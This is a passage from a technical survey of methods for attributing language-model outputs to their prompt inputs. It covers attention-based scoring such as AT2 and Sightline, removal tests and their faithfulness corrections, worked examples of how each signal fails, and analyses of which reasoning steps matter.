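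Other measures avoid running the model repeatedly. A gradient method differentiates the log-probability of the answer with respect to each token's embedding, which takes one backward pass. Averaging the attention weights of all heads takes even less computation. In the ContextCite tests, this average did almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suspected that averaging fails because it counts useful and useless heads equally. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient $\theta$ for each head:

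$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta^{\ell,h}\,\bar a^{\ell,h}(i)$$

where $\bar a^{\ell,h}(i)$ is the attention that the answer's positions give to source $i$. Suppose one head gives sentence A 0.3 and sentence B 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.5. A plain average favours B, by 0.3 to 0.2. With learned coefficients of 1 and 0.1, A wins by 0.31 to 0.15.

Training AT2's coefficients takes about 64,000 runs, with 32 random removals on each of 2,000 examples. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one run. AT2 predicted the effects of removal about as well as a linear model fitted separately to each answer using many removals, even when AT2's training examples came from a general dataset. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same kind of per-head features to predict what would happen if a model could not attend to a region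 of an image.

Relevance propagation passes the output score back through the layers, using rules that keep the total roughly constant. Chen and colleagues describe two versions. AttnLRP, from 2024, has rules for the softmax and for the products inside attention. CP-LRP, like other frozen-attention methods, ignores a token's effect on the attention pattern. Chen and colleagues object that different rules give different scores and that the approach provides no way to determine which rule is right.

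### Scoring the measures

Two common tests of faithfulness delete sources and measure how the answer's probability changes. The top-$k$ drop deletes the $k$ highest-scoring sources and measures the fall in the answer's log-probability. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the drop is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$, and a better measure should produce a larger drop. The linear datamodeling score tests the whole set of scores. It deletes random sets of sources, adds up the scores of those that remain, and checks whether the answer is more probable when the sum is higher. If A, B and C have scores of 3, 1 and 0, the answer should be most probable with A and B present, less probable with A alone, and least probable with B and C.

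These tests measure use by the effect of removing text, which favours methods that measure that effect directly or, like AT2, learn to predict it. Deleting text can also produce inputs unlike any in the training data. "Soft" tests try to reduce this problem by using each token's score, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping its embedding. One version keeps the important tokens and measures how well the prediction is preserved, while the other removes them and measures how much the prediction changes.

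In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that the soft tests compare methods on unequal amounts of text, because a method that assigns words higher scores keeps more of them. On film reviews with a Llama model, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for one method to 80 for random scores. Random scores ranked second out of eight on the test that keeps important words, although they contain no information about importance.

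Their remedy raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Suppose one method scores two words 0.8 and 0.4, and another scores them 0.64 and 0.16. They rank the words identically, but the first keeps 1.2 words on average and the second 0.8. The second method's scores are the squares of the first's, so the corrected test treats the two methods as equal.

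After the correction, every method beat random scores on the test that keeps important words. On the test that removes them, three of the eight methods did no better than random in each of the two models. The methods also tended to beat random scores only when the target was above one half. Huang and Chan could not tell whether models need that much surrounding text or whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. Earlier comparisons based on the uncorrected soft tests are therefore weak evidence for any particular method.

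### Sightline's test on real programs

Xu and colleagues study programs that insert values, such as a user's question or a retrieved document, into a prompt template. They count a value as used if the output copies or transforms its content, or if the content determines something about the output, such as a decision or the format. This definition does not depend on removing the value. In their data, 12% to 14% of values did not reach the output, although security software often assumes that every value does.

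The main test used 2,842 places where programs call a language model, from 2,103 repository families (a repository and its forks). These gave 4,918 pairs of a value and an output for each of four models. Because the real values were rarely available, a language model proposed plausible ones from the surrounding code. Three other models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1, labelled each pair independently and could then change their labels after seeing one another's reasons. The majority decided the final label. Their first labels agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When two of the paper's authors also labelled 200 pairs, agreement among all five was 0.74.

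Sightline reads the prompt and output in one run. For each head, it records the average and highest attention from the output's positions to a value in the prompt. It also records the value's share of the head's attention to the prompt, excluding the first token. A logistic regression on the logarithms of these numbers predicts whether the output used the value. Xu and colleagues trained the regression on an older collection that shared no repositories with the new one.

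Most values are used, so the reported score is Macro-F1, which averages a score for finding used values with one for finding unused values. Marking every value as used scores only about 47.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 86.0 | 84.1 | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Replacing the value | 80.2 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 78.7 |
| ContextCite | 76.6 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
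| Leave-one-out removal | 77.5 | 77.5 | 78.8 | 75.2 |
| AT2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| GIF (sensitivity to small changes) | 59.6 | 65.6 | 62.6 | 67.8 |

Nemotron is a hybrid with only 4 attention layers out of 42, and Sightline's lead there over replacement and ContextCite was not statistically significant.

Part of Sightline's lead could come from its training, since it learned from labels of which text the model used, while AT2 learned to predict the effect of removing text. But when Xu and colleagues trained every rival on the same labels, with some extra information about lengths, they still scored 3.2 to 23.8 points lower than Sightline. Averaging the attention heads within each layer, instead of keeping them separate, lowered Sightline's score by 6.6 to 13.7 points.

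One check used no model-written labels. Unusual names, numbers and web addresses were planted in prompts, and Sightline marked the planted value as used in all 476 cases where the output repeated it exactly.

When Xu and colleagues had each model read text that another had generated, as one would have to do for a closed model, Sightline's accuracy was on average only 0.4 points lower than when the generating model read its own text. Another model's attention can predict the labels because they depend only on the visible prompt and output. So Sightline is good at finding prompt content that the answer reflects, but that isn't quite the same as finding the computation a particular model used to produce the answer.

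### Limiting the number of misses

For a security tool, average accuracy may matter less than how often the tool overlooks a value that reached the output. To limit these misses, Xu and colleagues drew one used value from each of a set of repository families with known labels and sorted the values' scores. With 1,000 families and a target miss rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If new programs resemble the calibration set, the chance of missing a used value is at most 1% on average.

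At this setting, Sightline correctly dismissed 65.6% of unused values for Qwen3-8B, 58.5% for Granite, 61.6% for Gemma and 43.9% for Nemotron. The best other measure for each model dismissed 22.4% to 37.7%. When calibrated on the older collection, Sightline dismissed 56.2%, 54.4%, 60.1% and 43.8%, in the same order.

Sightline's miss rate can stay within the overall limit but exceed it for some groups of outputs. In a separate analysis that allowed an overall miss rate of 5%, Sightline missed 10.1% of used values among the fifth of Qwen3-8B's outputs in which the model was most confident. At the 1% target, setting a separate threshold for each confidence group kept the miss rate below 1% in every group, and Sightline still dismissed 42.5% to 61.0% of unused values.

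### How each signal can fail

Xu and colleagues proved that no single signal is enough to rule out influence, and they checked the proofs by computer. Each signal can fail this way in a very small model.

A model can read text without using it. Suppose head A gives 60% of its attention to value 1 and 40% to value 2. Head C attends only to value 1 and writes −0.6 times what A would write for it at full attention. If the values are single numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$, the two heads together write

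$$0.6x_1+0.4x_2-0.6x_1=0.4x_2$$

Both heads attend to value 1 more than value 2, but only value 2 affects the output. Any score that always rises with attention must rank value 1 at least as high as value 2. Sightline can give a head like C a negative weight, and in practice, forbidding negative weights lowered its AUROC from 96.5 to about 92. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen used value scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, so random guessing gives 50.

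The opposite error is to dismiss an input because the model barely attends to it. A head that responds to "urgent" may give almost no attention to the label "routine" on an email, even though changing the label to "urgent" would have reversed the answer. Such cases didn't arise in the Qwen3-8B data, where the typical value the model used got at least 1% of the attention in more than 1,000 of 1,152 heads.

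Gradients vanish when the model is confident. Let the answer "yes" have a logit of $20u$ and "no" a logit of 0, where $u$ represents the input. The gradient of the log-probability of "yes" is

$$20\,(1-p_{\text{yes}})$$

The gradient is 10 at $u=0$, where the two answers are equally likely. At $u=1$, one answer has almost all the probability, so the gradient is about 0.00000004, even though changing $u$ to −1 still flips the answer. For about one in five of its outputs, Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens.

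Removal fails when the prompt repeats itself. If a deadline appears in both an email and its summary, deleting either one leaves the other, so leave-one-out removal gives both a score of zero. A method that averages over random removals can do better. With two interchangeable copies, a given copy matters in the half of cases where the other is absent, so each gets half of the credit. Xu and colleagues tested this by adding two further copies of a value and one unrelated passage to each prompt, then checking whether each method scored the original value above the unrelated passage. They also tested the most confident fifth of outputs. The ranges cover the four models:

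| Method | AUROC with two extra copies | AUROC on the most confident outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 99.0–100.0 | 90.9–96.0 |
| AT2 | 88.2–99.6 | 87.9–89.4 |
| ContextCite | 64.9–90.4 | 89.4–90.2 |
| Leave-one-out removal | 54.0–68.8 | 84.2–88.9 |
| GIF | 62.6–73.7 | 62.5–75.3 |

Without the extra copies, leave-one-out removal had scored 92.9 to 96.6. The labels mark a value as used if the output reflects its content, so they mark every copy as used. Sightline's near-perfect scores therefore don't show that it can identify which copy the model relied on.

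### Why value size helped in one test and not the other

Multiplying attention by the length of the projected value improved results in Cunningham and Cirone's token-removal tests, but Xu and colleagues found that it did not improve Sightline's accuracy on Qwen3-8B, the only model on which they tried it. The results are compatible because the tasks differ in several ways.

Setting a long vector to zero removes more from a head's sum than zeroing a short one, so a vector's length directly affects the result of a removal test. Sightline's labels instead record whether the output reflects a passage, and a short vector can be enough to determine a decision.

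The scores also enter the two tests differently. Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens by the raw measure, which needs a common scale for heads that write large and small vectors. Sightline learns a separate weight for each head, and its features are logarithms:

$$\log\big(a\,\lVert p\rVert\big)=\log a+\log\lVert p\rVert$$

If a head's projected values all have a length of about 3, multiplying by length adds about 1.1 (ln 3) to every feature from that head. Sightline subtracts each feature's average before fitting, which removes this constant. Lengths vary between tokens, but averaging over a passage probably evens out some of the variation.

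Xu and colleagues tested only vector length, so it is not known whether using direction would help Sightline. Direction gave the largest gain in the removal tests, and a passage whose vectors cancel the rest of a head's output might well need different treatment from one whose vectors reinforce it.

### When the answer becomes part of the input

In a long answer, each token the model writes becomes a new source position for the tokens after it. The prompt then acts partly through the model's own text. Suppose an answer token depends 10% on prompt sentence A, 20% on sentence B and 70% on an earlier generated sentence, which itself depended 90% on A and 10% on B. The total shares are

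$$A: 0.1+0.7\times0.9=0.73,\qquad B: 0.2+0.7\times0.1=0.27$$

The direct shares alone would have ranked B above A. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does this calculation for whole answers and argues that methods that skip it credit the wrong parts of the prompt. In multi-turn conversations, the intermediate text can also be an earlier reply, and *Tokengeist* (2026) traces statements back through such chains.

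Duplication can make removal tests underestimate the influence of prompt text. To score one statement in an answer, ContextCite deletes prompt text but keeps the part of the answer already written. If the model has already copied a deadline into its reasoning, deleting the deadline from the prompt may have little effect, even though the conclusion depends on it. Regenerating the whole answer after the deletion would measure the total influence, but it would take much more computation, and the new answers would vary randomly.

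AT2 can also estimate which parts of a model's written reasoning led to its final answer, by treating those parts as sources. On DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, it predicted the effect of hiding them better than average attention or gradients did.

### Which reasoning steps matter

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding the sentences that later reasoning depends on. The study used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B and 20 solutions, one right and one wrong for each of 10 hard mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

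For their first measure, they stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer. Sentences that carried out calculations changed these answers the most. But a calculation may follow almost automatically from an earlier decision. If the model has already written "convert the number to decimal first", it will probably do the conversion even without the sentence that begins it.

The second measure therefore let the model continue freely. The model generated 100 solutions that kept a given sentence and 100 in which it wrote a new sentence in that place. The measure then compared the final answers, counting only replacements with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, now mattered more than calculations. The rankings differ because the first measure finds where the answer becomes available, while the second finds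 where the solution could have gone another way.

Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Those sentences were again mostly plans, doubts and checks. Disabling receiver heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads. The researchers then blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed.

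The methods give much more similar results for types of sentence than for individual sentences. The attention a sentence got from receiver heads had an average rank correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in the resampling test. Between attention blocking and resampling, the average rank correlation was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking keeps the later text fixed, so it misses influence that passes through newly written sentences. Even so, with correlations this low, any one method is a poor guide to a particular sentence's influence.

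*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the receiver-head analysis to another model from the same family, with 7 billion parameters, and again found that many influential sentences contained planning or reflection on the work. This evidence comes from attention alone.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, trace the routes from question to answer through individual tokens. They average attention over heads and layers to get a strength $W_{ik}$ for the link from token $i$ to a later token $k$, then calculate how much of each token's influence can reach the answer:

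$$h(i)=\sum_{k>i}W_{ik}\,h(k),\qquad W'_{ik}=\frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

with $h = 1$ at the answer. Suppose a token has a link of 0.6 to a dead end, one of 0.2 to a token with $h=0.5$, and one of 0.1 straight to the answer. Its own $h$ is 0.2, and the new weights $W'$ are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The strongest link drops out because it leads nowhere.

To test the resulting scores, Dong and colleagues stopped later positions from attending to 20% of the tokens in solutions to school mathematics problems by Qwen3-4B-Base, and let the model continue:

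| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Right answer became wrong or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The scores clearly identify tokens that matter to the continuation. It is less certain what those tokens contribute, because many are punctuation marks, line breaks, operators and repeated variable names. Blocking a punctuation mark may remove information gathered from earlier words, or it may only disturb an attention sink. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen punctuation marks and symbols would help distinguish these explanations.
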